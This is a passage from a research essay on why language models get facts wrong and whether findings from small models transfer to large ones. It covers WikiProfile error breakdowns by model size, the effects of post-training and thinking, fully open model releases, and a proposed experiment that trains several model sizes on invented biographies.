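Naseem's survey lists whether circuits generalise across models as a direction for future research, so the question is still open. The survey also reports that training on human feedback mainly changes the components that control a response's opening and style, and leaves those for knowledge largely unchanged. If so, findings about stored facts should carry over between differently trained models better than findings about abstention, which often depends on the first few tokens of the response.

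### How errors change with model size

The strongest evidence that findings from small models don't simply carry over to large ones comes from WikiProfile, a benchmark on which Calderon and colleagues tested four sizes of Gemma 3 alongside frontier models. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their results. "Unknown" means the model failed the knowledge test even with thinking.

| Model | Unknown, not encoded | Unknown, encoded | Share of unknown facts that were encoded | Share of encoded facts known without thinking |
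|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 13% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 28.9% | 34% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3% | 32.8% | 48% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 58% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 75% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 87% | 74% |

Most of the facts that the smallest models got wrong were missing from those models, whereas the frontier models had encoded most of the facts they got wrong. The contrast also appears between models from the same developer, with 58% of unknown facts encoded in GPT-5-mini and 75% in GPT-5. Commitment failures, where the first token of the right answer had substantial probability, also made up a larger share of errors in larger models.

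The last column suggests that larger models recall better, although Calderon and colleagues conclude that a larger model stores more but doesn't necessarily recall better. Gemma 3 27B recalled 47% of the facts it had encoded and Gemma 3 1B only 6%. Part of this difference may come from guessing, because a fact that the 1B model guessed from the Wikipedia passage would count as encoded even if the model then failed the ordinary questions about it. Even so, large models fail at recall less often than small ones. Failed recall accounts for most of their remaining errors because they lack so few of these facts.

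The types of question that models fail also change with size. Small models usually failed both the direct and the reverse questions about a fact. In larger models, the most common failure was on the reverse questions alone, which made up 40–50% of the total. Popularity affected recall substantially more than encoding in ten of the 13 models, but not in the three smallest Gemma models.

These differences affect how well a remedy appears to work. If *s*ₖ is the share of a model's errors that have cause *k*, and *e*ₖ is the share of those errors that a remedy corrects, then:

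share of all errors corrected = Σₖ *s*ₖ*e*ₖ

Suppose a new training method corrects half of all recall failures but no missing facts. Going by the table, it would correct 17% of the unknown facts in Gemma 3 4B and 44% in Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who tested it only on the small model might reject it, even though it corrects the same share of recall failures in both models. A method that helps only with missing facts would look much better in the small model than in the large one.

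Researchers can avoid this mistake by sorting errors by kind before studying them. Gemma 3 4B failed to recall nearly 600 facts it had encoded, which is plenty for an experiment on recall. But WikiProfile can't show whether the same remedy works equally well on these failures in small and large models, because it measures how common each kind of error is, not what causes it.

### Differences in post-training, thinking and search

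Post-training can matter more than size. Open models of similar size differed widely in how often they dropped correct answers after an objection that gave no reason, and closed models from competing developers differed widely in how often they abstained. A finding about abstention or sycophancy in one small model may therefore not hold for another small model, let alone a large closed one. Findings about penalties for wrong answers stated in the prompt are known to transfer poorly, since small models barely responded to the size of the penalty while frontier models abstained more as it rose.

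The models also differ in whether they were trained to reason before answering. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 were, whereas Calderon and colleagues prompted the Gemma models to do so. Prompting the three larger Gemma models to reason increased the number of questions they got right at least once in eight attempts, but reduced the number they got right consistently. In GPT-5 and Gemini 3, thinking increased both. Thinking recovered 11% of the encoded facts that Gemma 3 4B couldn't recall directly, compared with 21% for Gemma 3 27B and 64% for GPT-5.

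Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate the effect of this training from the effects of size and other differences. OLMo 3 would allow a better test, because Ai2 released both a thinking version and an ordinary instruction-tuned version, each with 7 billion parameters.

The causes of error change again when a model has a search tool. A chatbot that finds the parish page doesn't need to have learned Elin Marwick's birthday, but it may misread the page or open one about another Marwick. Experiments on recall from memory are most relevant to closed models with search turned off.

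### Fully open models and tools in late 2026

Until recently, fully open models were much smaller than the leading closed ones. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reports that on September 3, 2026, the research institute IFM published K2 Horizon, a family of six models, with their training data and intermediate checkpoints. The smallest is for devices such as smartwatches, and the largest, with 375 billion parameters, narrows the size gap with closed models.

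*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) presents a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token. Researchers could use it to check whether findings from models that use all their parameters for every token also hold for this design. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) includes an 8-billion-parameter model with downloadable training data and a checkpoint from each stage of post-training.

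OLMo 3 dates from November 2025, and Ai2's *Olmo 3* notes an update to version 3.1 that December. In March 2026, Ai2 introduced Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model that replaces some of the usual attention with recurrent layers. On November 30, Ai2 announced another series of fully open releases covering model training, research agents and multimodal AI.

Pythia, a family of 16 models from 2023, is still useful. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains that all 16 trained on the same data in the same order, so researchers can compare sizes while keeping the text constant. The text is still available in its training order, and *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses it to train new models with 31 million parameters. Retraining at this size takes little compute, but such a small model may retain too few facts for a study of recall. *What do Language Models Learn and When?*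 leaves out Pythia models below 410 million parameters because they performed poorly.

Researchers should check how much of a model's training text is public before they search it. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) gives the example of DR Tulu, a research agent with a public training pipeline. DR Tulu started from an open-weight model whose pretraining data aren't fully available, so a search could cover only part of what the agent trained on.

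For work on activations, Michaelov and colleagues recommend NNsight, a tool for changing a model's internal states, and the National Deep Inference Fabric, which gives researchers free access to those states in widely used open-weight models, so teams can study a large model without running it themselves. OLMoTrace finds passages in the training text that match a model's output, and outside researchers have begun to trace broader abilities to that text. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* reports that dialogue-rich writing about relationships between people had an outsized influence on OLMo's social reasoning. Researchers could use the same approach to find which kinds of text make a model more likely to guess.

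### An experiment across sizes

Researchers could measure how far findings transfer by training models of several sizes on the same text and testing whether the same remedies correct the same kinds of error. The text would include biographies of several thousand invented people. Each birthday would appear once, ten times or a hundred times, and half the people would share a surname with someone famous who has a different birthday.

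All the models would go through the same post-training. One size would also go through a second version that rewards abstention, to separate the effect of post-training from that of size. The researchers would test every model without search, with thinking on and then off, and sort its errors by cause using the methods of the single-answer study.

They would then apply each remedy at every size. For example, they would try varied wording for facts that a model stores but can't recall. Before testing the largest model, they would use only the smaller models' results to predict *e*ₖ, the share of each kind of error that its remedy should correct, and publish the prediction. Suppose varied wording corrected 70% of recall failures at 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters. A result near 70% at 375 billion would be strong evidence that the finding transfers, even if recall failures made up a very different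 share of that model's errors. A result of 10% would mean that the largest model's recall failures have another cause, or at least need another remedy.

Training a model with 375 billion parameters for one experiment would be very expensive. The six K2 Horizon models could allow a cheaper first test if they share most of their training text. Researchers could count how often real facts appear in that text and compare the errors at each model size, then train the smaller models further on the invented biographies. This would show whether the mix of errors changes in the way WikiProfile suggests, but it would give weaker evidence about what causes errors in the largest model.

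The experiment could also include a closed model if its developer agreed. The developer would add the same invented biographies to the training text of its next model and let outside researchers question the model with search turned off. The researchers would know exactly how often each birthday had appeared, and the developer wouldn't have to publish the rest of its training text.
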